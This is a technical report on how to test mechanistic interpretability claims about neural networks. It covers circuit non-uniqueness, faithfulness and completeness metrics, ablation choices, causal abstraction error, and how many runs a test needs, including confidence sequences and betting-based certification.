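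As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

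XOR has only four inputs apart from noise, so it only weakly constrains an explanation, and a richer task might have fewer explanations. Networks that had to compute several gates at once did have fewer explanations per gate, up to about four gates, which is some evidence for this. Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that uniqueness doesn't matter so long as an explanation predicts and controls the network's behaviour. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to steer a model, but a passed test then doesn't show that the explanation is the only circuit for XOR in the network. To choose between two explanations, a tester can change neurons that one uses and the other leaves out. This tests the second explanation's claim that no other neurons matter.

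Different networks can also compute the same function by different mechanisms. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues studied small networks that add two numbers a and b modulo p. One algorithm was already known, the "clock", which places both numbers on a circle and adds their angles by multiplying sines and cosines. They found that some networks instead use a "pizza" algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two points. The midpoint lies in the direction of half the summed angle or directly opposite it, and either is enough to recover the sum. When a and b are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is near the centre and the pizza's signal is weak, whereas the clock's signal is equally strong for every pair. A test that checks only the answers accepts both algorithms, but one that measures how the logits vary with a − b can distinguish them.

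### When the comparison rule decides

A claim that two models share a circuit can also be empty because of how researchers compare the circuits. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied transformers with about 416 million parameters that predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. They generated the proofs from fixed rules and varied only the surface form, so differences between circuits could not come from a change of task. One model was dense, and in another 75% of the weights were fixed at zero. For each model they listed the ten attention heads with the highest scores in the circuit, then divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on either.

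On proofs that both models got right, the overlap was 0.666, but most of it came from how the selection rule broke ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the rule chose among them by their position in the model, which favours the same heads in both models. Breaking ties at random reduced the overlap to 0.028. Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.163, against 0.155 for a random baseline. A separate scoring method, which produced no ties at the cutoff, gave a head overlap of 0.00585, against 0.00534 expected by chance. The original rule would have made almost any two models with many tied heads seem to share a circuit.

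High agreement can be uninformative even within one model. When Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit twice from the same model, the two versions' connections overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but at 75% sparsity random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77. They recommend reporting the extraction rule, the threshold, the tie-breaking rule, the random baseline and the level of comparison.

Another of the paper's claims did exclude something. Some components were in the circuit for a compound proof but in none of the circuits for its simpler parts, so ablating them in the sparse model should damage compound proofs and spare the simple ones. Ablating them reduced accuracy on the five compound tasks from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, while accuracy on the matching simple tasks stayed at 99.5% or above.

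In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a test for whether two models share a mechanism that doesn't require saying what the mechanism is. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism intact. They then measure similarity by how well a linear map can turn one model's activations into another's. The resulting score, called congruity, is 1 if a model is no more similar to its own variants than to the other model, and 0 if it is always more similar to its own variants.

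They checked the method on transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They built these to follow six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 within the sorting group, and fell to 0.01 between sorting and counting. All the models were right at least 96% of the time, so their answers alone would hardly have distinguished them. For the indirect-object task, congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

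This is only a partial answer, because a high score doesn't show what the shared mechanism is, and the method requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took this information from earlier circuit studies, so any doubt about those circuits also applies to their results.

### Control tests

The practical way to find out whether a test can reject anything is to run it on cases that should fail. These controls must get the same treatment as the real claim, including the same family of maps, amount of training and pass mark.

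One control is to run the same search on a network with the same architecture and random weights. If the search finds a good alignment there, as it did in the random Pythia models, the alignment comes from the map rather than the network, and a high score on the trained network is weak evidence for the claim. But this control is easy to pass, because a random network can't do the task, so any test that includes enough ordinary runs will reject it.

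A harder control is a deliberately wrong algorithm that gives the right answers on ordinary inputs, so that only interventions can expose it. For the comparison circuit, we could exchange the labels and claim that P holds the comparison of the units digits and Q holds the comparison of the tens digits. If the original account is correct, random swaps of P will contradict the wrong account about half the time, so a handful of runs will be enough to reject it.

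The tester can also check the pass mark with a subtler control, the earlier mistaken account that assigns U to heads that do nothing. That account agreed with the model on 94.5% of random swaps, so a test with a pass mark of 90% would accept it. The tester then has to raise the pass mark or choose swaps that are more likely to expose the error.

If the claimed algorithm was matched to the network by a search over alignments, the wrong algorithm needs its own search, because it would fail too easily if checked only at the places found for the claimed one. In the addition example, Sutter and colleagues found that their maps could also make the carry signal change the answer by amounts other than ten. No sensible algorithm for addition does that, so a test that accepts it can't support the claim about carrying.

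It helps to vary both the network and the algorithm, as Méloux and colleagues did with their simulated systems, because a test can reject one type of control and miss the other. Rotations did poorly on untrained Pythia models, but they might still not reject a wrong algorithm in a trained one.

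## Choosing the distance, and what faithfulness scores measure

A faithfulness score measures distance to a property only if it counts disagreements. Interchange intervention accuracy does this, and it equals one minus a distance. Many other scores compare averages, so a circuit can score perfectly on them even if it disagrees with the model on every input.

### Counting disagreements

Interchange intervention accuracy compares two functions, N(x, i) and A(x, i), which are the answers of the network and the algorithm on input x under intervention i. Geiger and colleagues measure it under a stated distribution of interventions. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this accuracy as its faithfulness metric, so a faithfulness of 98% in that paper means a distance of 2%.

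A distance of zero means that two functions agree on every input the distribution can produce. The distance between two functions is at most the sum of their distances from a third. For example, if a circuit disagrees with the model on 2% of inputs, and an algorithm disagrees with the circuit on 3%, then the algorithm disagrees with the model on at most 5%. Two functions either agree or disagree on each input, so the share of disagreements in a random sample of inputs estimates the distance.

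The tester still has to decide when two outputs count as the same. For the indirect-object task, the tester could compare which of the two names scores higher, which token scores highest overall, or the probabilities of all tokens. Asiaee allows any measure of discrepancy between 0 and 1, and defines fidelity as one minus its average. Total variation distance suits a comparison of all the probabilities. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to any set of next tokens. It adds up in the same way as a count of disagreements, unlike the more common Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is an average log ratio of probabilities.

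Comparing only final answers can hide differences in the strength of an effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares copying a direction learned by distributed alignment search with copying the whole activation vector at the same place. Copying the direction often had the larger effect, although less was copied, which suggests that the search produced part of the effect. In 8,800 of the 16,489 cases where this excess was significant, copying the direction also gave significantly higher accuracy. In nearly all the others, the two accuracies did not differ significantly, so comparing them would have missed the excess.

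### Comparing averages

Wang and colleagues score their circuit by its *margin*, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. F(M) is the model's average margin over the task's sentences, and F(C) is the same average for the circuit run alone. Their *faithfulness* criterion requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. F(M) is 3.56 and the gap is 0.46, or 13% of F(M), so they report that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

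Opposite errors can cancel in such a score. Suppose the model's margins on two equally likely sentences are 3 and −1, and the circuit's are −1 and 3. Both averages are 1, so the gap is zero and the circuit recovers 100% of the model's performance. Yet the model picks the right name only in the first sentence and the circuit only in the second, so they disagree on both and the distance is 1, the largest possible. The score can also understate how closely a circuit matches the model's decisions. A circuit that halves every margin recovers only 50% of the model's performance, although it makes all the same decisions.

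GPT-2 Small picks the right name 99.3% of the time, so a complete reversal like this would show up in its circuit's average, but a milder one might not. A circuit with a margin of 4 on 90% of sentences and −5 on the other 10% averages 3.1, the same as the 26-head circuit, but would disagree with the model on about a tenth of the sentences.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that the real circuit's recovery varies widely between sentences. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

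The score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Wang and colleagues divided one average by the other. Miller and colleagues instead computed a percentage for each sentence and averaged the percentages, which gave a substantially higher result. In the two-sentence example, the separate ratios are −1/3 and −3, so averaging them gives −167% instead of 100%.

Activation patching has a similar score, the *normalised recovery ratio*. The experimenter runs the model on a clean sentence and on a corrupted one, then repeats the corrupted run with some activations copied from the clean run. In Asiaee's version, the recovery for each pair is

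(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is a margin. Values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1, and only then does one take the average. This stops an overshoot on one sentence from compensating for a shortfall on another, but the average still isn't one minus the share of changed decisions. If the corrupted margin is −3 and the clean margin is 3, a recovery of 60% restores the right answer and a recovery of 40% does not. If the corrupted margin is 1, the answer is right even with no recovery at all.

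Using a different averaged score doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits by KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference, and checked each ranking against the circuits' behaviour on held-out data. Each score gave the wrong ranking for some pairs, and for some pairs all three did.

### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues point out that a faithful circuit can still leave out something important. Their example is a model with two identical circuits in parallel, C₁ and C₂, that gives the right answer if either works. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that includes only C₁ omits half of the mechanism.

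They therefore added a *completeness* criterion. For every subset K of the circuit's components, the *incompleteness score*

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In the example, let K be the whole of C₁. Nothing remains of the proposed circuit, while the model still works through C₂, so the score is large.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to check. Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets and each functional group of heads, and all the scores were small. Then they built subsets one component at a time, each time adding the one that made the score largest, and reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's average margin.

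These results are consistent. If ten random subsets are all good, we can be 95% confident only that at most about 26% of all subsets are bad. Completeness is a claim about the worst subset, so random sampling can't establish it when bad subsets are rare.

The completeness criterion caught an error that faithfulness missed. A simpler circuit left out the heads that take over when the name movers fail and the heads that push against the right answer. Its gap from the model was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. Tests on random subsets and whole groups of heads quickly showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, although the targeted search found similarly large incompleteness scores for both circuits.

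Completeness scores also compare averages, so errors can cancel. To get a distance, one can sample a sentence and a subset K together, ablate K in both the model and the circuit, and measure how often they predict different names. This distance is over pairs of inputs and interventions. If it is small, the model and circuit disagree on few pairs, but they may still disagree often when a rarely sampled subset is ablated.

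*Minimality* is the requirement that every component in the circuit matters. For each component v there must be a subset K of the others such that

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. One suitable K is enough, so the experimenter can search for it. Every head in the circuit changed the average margin by at least 1% of the model's 3.56. A change of 0.036 might not alter a single decision, however, and a head that reversed many decisions in both directions could leave the average unchanged. Minimality also says nothing about how close the circuit is to the model. Its purpose is to keep irrelevant heads out of the explanation.

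### The ablation is part of the claim

To run a circuit alone, the experimenter has to choose activations for the rest of the network. In 2024, Miller and colleagues showed how much this choice matters. They listed six choices in an ablation experiment, including which kind of component to ablate, what value to replace it with, and at which token positions. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination.

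The 87% for the indirect-object circuit came from replacing the activations of whole heads with averages, except at the positions where the circuit uses each head. Using activations from other sentences instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every position. Computing the averages from more reference sentences raised it, and ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised it to a median well over 100%. Miller and colleagues found this last result worrying because Wang and colleagues had specified their circuit by its connections and positions, so ablating connections is the most direct test of their hypothesis.

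Each ablation method turns the same 26 heads into a different function that maps sentences to names. The scores are therefore distances or averages for different functions, not noisy measurements of one quantity.

Even when a network's algorithm is known, which connections belong to its circuit depends on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer built by Tracr, a compiler that translates programs into transformer weights. At each position, the transformer outputs the share of earlier characters that are an "x". One connection supplies an attention head with only the token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing, so under that method the connection is outside the circuit. Setting the value to zero removes the position information, so under zero ablation the connection is part of the circuit.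 An earlier study had used the zero-ablation circuit as its reference but searched for it with replacements from other inputs, and none of its three search algorithms fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the search and the reference circuit, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

### From a score to a distance

Three simple bounds connect the scores that researchers report to the distances that a tester needs. The bounds follow from standard inequalities. This report applies them to circuits, but that application is not a published theorem about networks.

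**From score gaps to decisions.** Let a(x) and b(x) be the margins of the model and the circuit on input x, and let η be the average of |a(x) − b(x)|. Suppose the model's margin is larger than m, in either direction, on all but a share β of the inputs. Then

share of inputs with different decisions ≤ β + η/m

The circuit chooses the other name only if its margin reaches or crosses zero, which requires a gap at least as large as the model's own margin. For inputs outside the share β, that means a gap of more than m. Gaps that large can occur on at most a share η/m of the inputs, because otherwise they alone would push the average gap above η.

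With η at 0.2, m at 2 and β at 3%, the decisions differ on at most 13% of inputs. The real figure may be much lower, but the term η/m can't be improved without further information. For example, if the model's margin is just above 2 everywhere, and the circuit's margin matches it on 90% of inputs and is just below zero on the rest, then η is about 0.2 and the decisions differ on 10% of inputs.

The absolute value has to be inside the average. The 0.46 that Wang and colleagues report is a difference between two averages, so η could be much larger. In the example with margins of (3, −1) and (−1, 3), the difference between the averages is 0 but η is 4. The bound is mainly useful for interpreting published results that give η, because anyone who runs the experiment has both margins for every sentence and can count the decisions that differ.

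**From test inputs to deployment.** Suppose that no input is more than W times as likely in deployment as in the test. Each disagreement then contributes at most W times as much to the deployment distance as it did to the test distance, so

distance in deployment ≤ W × distance in the test

This bound can be exact, as it is for the number-comparison circuit. Under the mistaken account with the idle heads, restricting the base pairs to those with equal tens digits raised the disagreement from 5.5% to 49.5%. Such pairs are one ninth of all pairs, so W is 9 and the bound is 9 × 5.5% = 49.5%.

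The same bound applies when the interventions change, but W can then grow quickly. For an algorithm with two variables, raising the chance of swapping each variable from 10% to 50% makes W equal to 25. A tester who wants to concentrate on suspected failures can keep W small by drawing some tests from the original distribution, as Asiaee does. If half the tests are drawn this way, W is at most 2.

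If deployment can produce inputs that the test never does, there is no finite W. For example, Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentions the indirect object again, such as a remark that Mary had a good day, before the sentence in which John gives her something. GPT-2 Small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. With an extra mention of John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. The 15 original templates never repeat the indirect object, so no number of tests on them could have bounded the error rate on sentences that do.

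The bound also requires a score that counts disagreements. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports normalised scores for automatically found circuits containing 5% of GPT-2's connections. A circuit found on two-person sentences scored 0.07 on those sentences, −0.41 on a variant with filler text and −0.62 on sentences with three people. One minus the fraction of inputs on which the circuit and model disagree can't be negative, so these scores show that the circuit does badly on the new sentences but not how often it disagrees with the model.

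**From one candidate to "some circuit exists".** The distance to a claim that some suitable circuit exists is the smallest error of any permitted circuit. The error of a particular candidate can't be smaller than that, so

distance to the claim ≤ error of the candidate

A candidate's error is an upper bound on how far the claim is from being true, because a better candidate may exist. An error of 2% therefore shows that the claim is within 2% of being true, but an error of 40% shows little about the actual distance.

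The biased model says "yes" whenever a + 3 exceeds b. It is at distance zero from the claim that some weighted sum of the digits, compared with some threshold, reproduces its answers. But not every rule the claim permits matches the model. The rule for correct comparison has an error of 3.3% against the model's answers, and a rule that gives every digit a weight of zero and always answers "no" has an error of about 53%.

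For the same reason, if a search for an alignment ends with low interchange intervention accuracy, that doesn't show that the open-alignment claim is far from true.

### What swaps can miss

Interchange intervention accuracy is a genuine distance, but it covers only the final answer, and only swaps of the activations that the explanation names. Méloux and colleagues propose a broader measure, the *Causal Abstraction Error*. One version works as follows:

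1. Choose one or more of the algorithm's variables at random and give them random values.
2. Find activations that the alignment map translates into those values, and write them into the network.
3. With some probability, also overwrite the components that the explanation leaves out with noise or random values. According to the explanation, this should make no difference.
4. Run both models, translate the network's result into the algorithm's variables, including intermediate ones if desired, and measure the discrepancy.
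5. Average the discrepancy over many repetitions.

A second version draws the activations first and translates them into values of the variables. Both versions give zero error for the same explanations, but their nonzero errors can differ because they sample different interventions. If the discrepancy is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, the error is a distance on a larger domain, with more kinds of intervention and more outputs to compare.

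With total variation as the discrepancy, errors also add up along a chain of explanations. If a description of a chip's logic gates has an error of 2% relative to its transistors, and a description of its instructions has an error of 3% relative to the gates, the description of the instructions has an error of at most 5% relative to the transistors. This holds only if the intervention distributions at the three levels match.

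The benchmark for these measures has ten systems, including a simulated gas explained by the ideal gas law, predators and prey explained by population equations, a gene network, a transformer compiled from a sorting program, and the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor. Méloux and colleagues made false explanations, for example by reversing a comparison in the sorting program. They also damaged some systems, for example by fixing one bit of the processor's main register at zero. They wanted a measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, to give at most 0.10 to a valid explanation and at least 0.15 to an invalid one.

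Many measures failed the first requirement because they were sensitive to statistical details unrelated to the mechanism. Others rarely flagged valid explanations but missed many invalid ones. Measures based on causal abstraction best separated valid from invalid explanations. The new error also increased with how wrong an explanation was. For the ideal gas law, it was 0.02 in a thin gas, rose as the gas became denser, and approached 1 when the particles interacted strongly.

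Six smaller experiments each contain one mistake that ordinary runs don't reveal. In the table, "caught" means that a measure's scores for the valid and invalid cases differed significantly over 100 runs.

| What is wrong | The system | The false explanation | Interchange accuracy | New error, left-out parts untouched | New error in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | A left-out resource scales the final number of prey | Only the initial numbers of prey and predators matter | Missed | Missed | Caught |
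| Backup path | y is true if m is true, or if exactly one of a and b is true | y copies m; a and b do nothing | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Wrong intermediate value | m = 2x, z = m + 3 | m = 3x, z = ⅔m + 3 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Spurious step | m = 2x + 1; separately, y = 3x + 2 | y = 1.5m + 0.5 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Values that never occur | y is true if m ≥ 2, but m is only ever 0 or 2 | y is true if m ≥ 1 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
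| Missing step | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | y = 3x + 2, without m | Missed | Caught | Caught |

The first two misses occur because the resource, a, and b are outside the explanation, so no swap of the explanation's variables changes them. The backup path does nothing until something changes a or b separately. GPT-2 Small has similar backup heads that take over when the name movers fail, and the simpler circuit of Wang and colleagues left them out.

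The third miss also follows from the definition. If we copy m from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, m becomes 10 in the system and 15 in the explanation, but z is 13 in both. Every swap gives the right output, although the explanation is wrong about every non-zero value of m. Setting m to 6 in both exposes the mistake, because the system then gives 9 and the explanation gives 7. This is a counterexample to the view in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) that an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% means the algorithm exactly abstracts the network.

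The last two rows are harder to explain. Copying m from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 should expose the missing step, since the system's y becomes 17 while the explanation's stays at 5. Swaps between ordinary runs should not expose a mistake about m = 1, because m is never 1 in those runs. Méloux and colleagues report the opposite in both cases. Their two results probably depend on how they implemented the swaps or added noise, so they are weak evidence about interchange intervention accuracy.

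The main benchmark offers less support for intervening on left-out components than its size suggests, because in most of its ten systems the explanation leaves nothing out. Méloux and colleagues name the gene network and a small adding circuit as the exceptions, but they also describe the adding circuit as having no left-out components. The clearest evidence is therefore the first two rows of the table, which they designed to show this problem. The argument for these interventions doesn't depend on the benchmark, because only a test that changes the left-out components can refute a claim that they don't matter.

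How the tester changes the left-out parts also matters. In the experiment with values that never occur, noise in those parts sometimes pushed the system into states it would not normally reach. This raised the error of the valid explanation and made the invalid one harder to detect.

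## How many runs a fully specified claim needs

A claim is fully specified if it fixes the right answer for every case, where a case is an input or an input together with an intervention. One example is the account of the comparison circuit, in which the heads in P compare the tens digits and those in Q compare the units digits. It predicts "yes" or "no" for any pair of numbers and any swap. The obvious test is to draw cases at random, run the network on each, and reject the claim at the first wrong prediction.

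### The basic bound

Suppose the claim is wrong on at least a share ε of cases. A single random case then fails to expose it with probability at most 1 − ε, and n independent random cases all fail to expose it with probability at most

(1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−εn)

This is no more than δ if

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε

With ε at 1% and δ at 5%, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so 300 runs are enough. The test never rejects a claim that is right on every case.

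This bound depends on neither the size of the network nor the number of possible cases. The comparison circuit has about 530 billion combinations of a base pair and swaps, but testing a random 300 of them is enough. A model a thousand times larger would also need 300 runs, although each would take more compute. The bound holds for any distribution the tester can sample from. A company could test a claim on a random sample of its users' prompts without knowing how to describe their distribution, but the guarantee would cover only prompts from that distribution.

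Increasing resolution takes many more runs than increasing confidence. With ε at 1%, lowering δ from 5% to 0.1% raises the count from 300 to 691. With δ at 5%, lowering ε from 1% to 0.1% raises it from 300 to about 3,000.

The proof requires the cases to be independent of each other and of the claim. Three hundred sentences from one of the 15 indirect-object templates are not a random sample from all 15. A researcher who has adjusted an alignment map until it worked on 300 particular swaps can no longer use those swaps to test it.

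A claim that leaves a choice among several functions needs more runs. *Quantum Property Testing* notes that a number of queries proportional to (log s)/ε is enough for a property with s members. The tester accepts if at least one member agrees with every run. A bad network could match any of the s members by chance, so the tester replaces δ with δ/s in the bound. With 1,000 candidate functions, the number of runs rises from 300 to about 990.

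### Why fewer runs will not do

Testing any property that some objects have and others are far from takes a number of queries that must grow in proportion to 1/ε, as it does for the all-zeros string. Fischer (2024) proved this in *A basic lower bound for property testing*. The proof takes an object U that is far from the property and the nearest object V that has it. Changing V into U at only some of the positions where they differ produces a hybrid. The hybrid's distance to the property is exactly the share of positions changed, because if it were any closer, some other object with the property would be nearer to U than V is. A tester with few queries rarely reads some of the positions where U and V differ. If the changes are at those positions, the tester usually reads the same values it would read on V, so it can't reject the hybrid without also rejecting V.

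For a fully specified claim with "yes" or "no" answers, this means that a tester that may err a third of the time needs at least 1/(3ε) queries, or 34 when ε is 1%. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because those answers match V's until the tester queries an input whose answer was changed.

By a variant of the argument, the minimum is close to 300 runs when δ is 5%. Suppose a network gives wrong answers on a random 1% of an enormous number of equally likely cases. The tester sees no wrong answers in q runs with probability about 0.99^q. If it accepts a correct network at least 95% of the time, it accepts this one with probability at least 0.95 × 0.99^q. That is below 5% only if q is at least 293.

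A tester can use fewer runs only with some idea of where the errors are. The mistaken account of the comparison circuit with the idle heads is wrong on 5.5% of random swaps of U, so exposing it with 95% probability takes 53 runs. If the tester uses only base pairs with equal tens digits, it takes 5.

### When some errors are acceptable

Few claims about trained networks are right on every case. Someone who would accept an error rate like GPT-2 Small's 0.7% on the indirect-object task has to estimate the claim's error rate, because rejecting at the first mismatch would be too strict.

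The simplest estimate is the share of mismatches in n random runs. Hoeffding's inequality is a standard bound on how far an average of values between 0 and 1 strays from its expected value. It guarantees that the estimate is within r of the true error rate, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2r²)

With r at 0.01 and δ at 5%, that is about 18,400 runs. Halving r quadruples the count.

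Fewer runs are needed when the error rate is low. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, an error rate of 50%, where the results of individual runs vary most. At an error rate of 1%, their standard deviation is about 0.1 instead of 0.5. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) constructs confidence intervals whose width in large samples is proportional to the true standard deviation, which the tester doesn't need to know in advance. The large-sample formula for the width implies that about 730 runs would be enough to estimate an error rate of 1% to within one percentage point, although the formula is only approximate for so few runs.

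Often the tester needs a decision and not an estimate. A tolerant tester can count mismatches and accept if their share is below the midpoint of its two limits, ε1 and ε2. By Chernoff's inequality, which is tighter than Hoeffding's for rare events, each kind of mistake has a probability of at most δ if

n ≥ 8 ε2 ln(1/δ) / (ε2 − ε1)²

This gives about 4,800 runs to tell a 1% mismatch rate from a 2% rate. An exact calculation lowers the number to about 1,700, with the tester accepting if it finds 24 or fewer mismatches. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 73,800, because the estimate would have to be accurate to within half a percentage point.

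If ε2 is always twice ε1, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to 1/ε2, much as in the basic bound. The number rises steeply as the two limits approach each other. By the same formula, telling 1% from 1.1% takes about 264,000 runs.

### Stopping when the result looks good

These counts hold if the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. In practice, experimenters watch the results and stop when they seem clear. If the claim allows no errors, stopping at the first mismatch is harmless, because one mismatch refutes the claim. Stopping early to accept a claim can raise the chance of accepting a false one.

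Suppose a claim's true error rate is 2%, high enough that the tester should reject it. After 50 runs, the tester accepts the claim if the share of mismatches is below 1%. This happens only if all 50 runs match, which has a probability of 36%. If there was a mismatch, the tester can look again after 100 runs and after 150, and these extra looks raise the chance of wrongly accepting the claim.

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) measures this effect in simulated surveys where respondents choose between randomly generated political candidates. The candidates' attributes had no influence on the choices. A standard test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% still gave a false positive in about 35% of the simulations when the researcher ran it after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. With no limit on the sample size, the rate can reach 100%, according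 to *Always Valid Inference* (2015).

The remedy is a *confidence sequence*, which gives an interval after every run. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval in the sequence contains the true value, however long the experiment continues. The tester can therefore check the interval at any time and stop for any reason.

The simplest construction that Asiaee uses divides the permitted failure probability among the runs. Run n gets a share

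δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²)

and the shares add up to δ. The interval after run n comes from Hoeffding's inequality with δ_n in place of δ. This is expensive. It takes about 139,000 runs for the interval to shrink to 0.01 on either side of the estimate, compared with 18,400 for a tester who doesn't look until the end.

### Betting against an error rate

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas have a cheaper construction, which they explain as a series of bets. Choose an error rate m that the tester hopes to rule out, and imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each run before it happens. Let B be 1 if the run is a mismatch and 0 if it is a match. Each run multiplies the gambler's capital by

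1 + λ(B − m)

where λ is the stake, which can depend on earlier results but not on the current one.

If m = 10% and λ = −½, a match multiplies the capital by 1.05 and a mismatch multiplies it by 0.55. If the error rate is 10%, the expected factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the game is fair and no choice of stakes can make money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. With δ at 5%, the tester can rule out an error rate of 10% as soon as the capital reaches 20, however often they have checked the results. To produce a confidence sequence, the tester plays one such game for every possible m and keeps the values not yet ruled out.

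The basic bound is a limiting case of this. A gambler who stakes everything on a match multiplies the capital by 1/(1 − m) each time, so n matches in a row bring it to at least 1/δ exactly when (1 − m)^n ≤ δ. For m = 10% and δ = 5%, that takes 29 matches. This gambler loses all the capital at the first mismatch. Staking less makes it possible to survive a few mismatches but requires more matches, 62 in a row with λ fixed at −½.

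### Certified Interventional Fidelity

In July 2026, Asiaee applied confidence sequences to claims about neural networks and called the method Certified Interventional Fidelity. The evaluator declares an input distribution D and an intervention distribution Π, and the quantity to estimate (the *estimand*) is the average score over both. For interchange interventions, this is the share of mismatches, or one minus the fidelity. For activation patching, it is the average recovery.

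To certify that the fidelity is at least 0.90, the evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Draw an input from D and an intervention from Π.
2. Run the network and the explanation, and score the result.
3. Update the confidence sequence.
4. Certify the claim if the whole interval is at or above 0.90. Otherwise return to the first step, unless the budget has run out.

Reaching the limit on runs leaves the claim uncertified but doesn't refute it. The guarantee covers a single claim chosen in advance, so someone who has searched through many circuits needs a smaller δ for each.

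The evaluator may also concentrate on interventions where the claim seems likely to fail. Each intervention is then drawn from Π with probability 1 − α and from a distribution of the evaluator's choice with probability α. The evaluator can change that distribution in response to earlier results. To keep the estimand the same, the evaluator multiplies each score by a weight, the probability of the intervention under Π divided by its probability under the mixture. The weight is never more than 1/(1 − α), which limits how much any single run can affect the average.

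The same weighting works for inputs. For the comparison circuit, suppose half the base pairs are drawn from all 8,100 pairs and the other half only from pairs with equal tens digits. Equal-tens pairs then make up 5/9 of the sample instead of 1/9, so they get a weight of 1/5, and all other pairs get a weight of 2. The mistaken account with the idle heads is wrong on 27.5% of these runs, five times the rate with plain sampling. All its errors are on equal-tens pairs, which have a weight of 1/5, so the weighted average is 5.5%, the true rate.

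Asiaee's first experiment used a small network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Several methods shrank its second hidden layer, which had 512 units. Each test used two images and, with probability p for each remaining unit, replaced the unit's value on one image with its value on the other. The test then checked whether the original and reduced networks still named the same digit. The run counts below are for certifying a fidelity of 0.90 with 95% confidence when p is 0.1.

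| Reduction method | Units kept | Fidelity at p = 0.5 | Fidelity at p = 0.1 | Runs with Hoeffding | Runs with betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | – | 1.000 | 889 | 64 |
| Drop the units that vary least | 256 | 0.689 | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merge units using learned linear maps | 256 | 0.559 | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Drop random units | 256 | 0.521 | 0.954 | 3,549 | 249 |
| Merge units using learned linear maps | 64 | 0.462 | 0.929 | Over 10,000 | 1,813 |

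The first row compares the network with itself, so there are no mismatches and the counts follow from the formulas. The Hoeffding interval shrinks to 0.10 on either side at 889 runs. Asiaee's gambler never stakes more than ½, so it needs at least 62 runs. It needs two more because the stakes start at zero and take a few runs to reach the limit.

Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the fidelity of the best reduction from 0.990 to 0.689, and none of the twelve reduced networks that Asiaee tested at p = 0.5 reached 0.90. With 256 units, a p of 0.1 replaces about 26, while a p of 0.5 replaces about half and leaves the layer with an even mixture of two images that ordinary use might never produce. How the reduced network handles such mixtures may not matter to someone who only wants a smaller network for ordinary images, but it should matter to someone who claims that the reduced layer has the same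 causal structure as the original. That person can conclude little from a fidelity of 0.990 without knowing p.

The choice of score also began to matter at p = 0.5. Counting disagreements gave a fidelity of 0.674, while a capped version of KL divergence gave 0.578. At p = 0.2 and below, the intervals for the different scores overlapped.

A fourth method, "hard pruning", scored about 0.10 even when it kept 384 of the 512 units, which is no better than guessing among ten digits. Keeping 384 units at random scored 0.988. The hard pruning result looks like a fault in the experiment, and Asiaee doesn't explain the difference.

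The second experiment used GPT-2 Small and the indirect-object task. Asiaee copied the activations of 3 to 13 attention heads from a clean sentence into a corrupted one and measured how much of the right name's lead over the wrong name returned. The 13-head circuit had an average recovery of 0.972. To certify that the true average was at least 0.90, the betting method needed 102 patched runs and the Hoeffding sequence needed 1,875. To certify 0.95, the betting method needed 357 runs, and the Hoeffding sequence needed more than the budget of 2,000.

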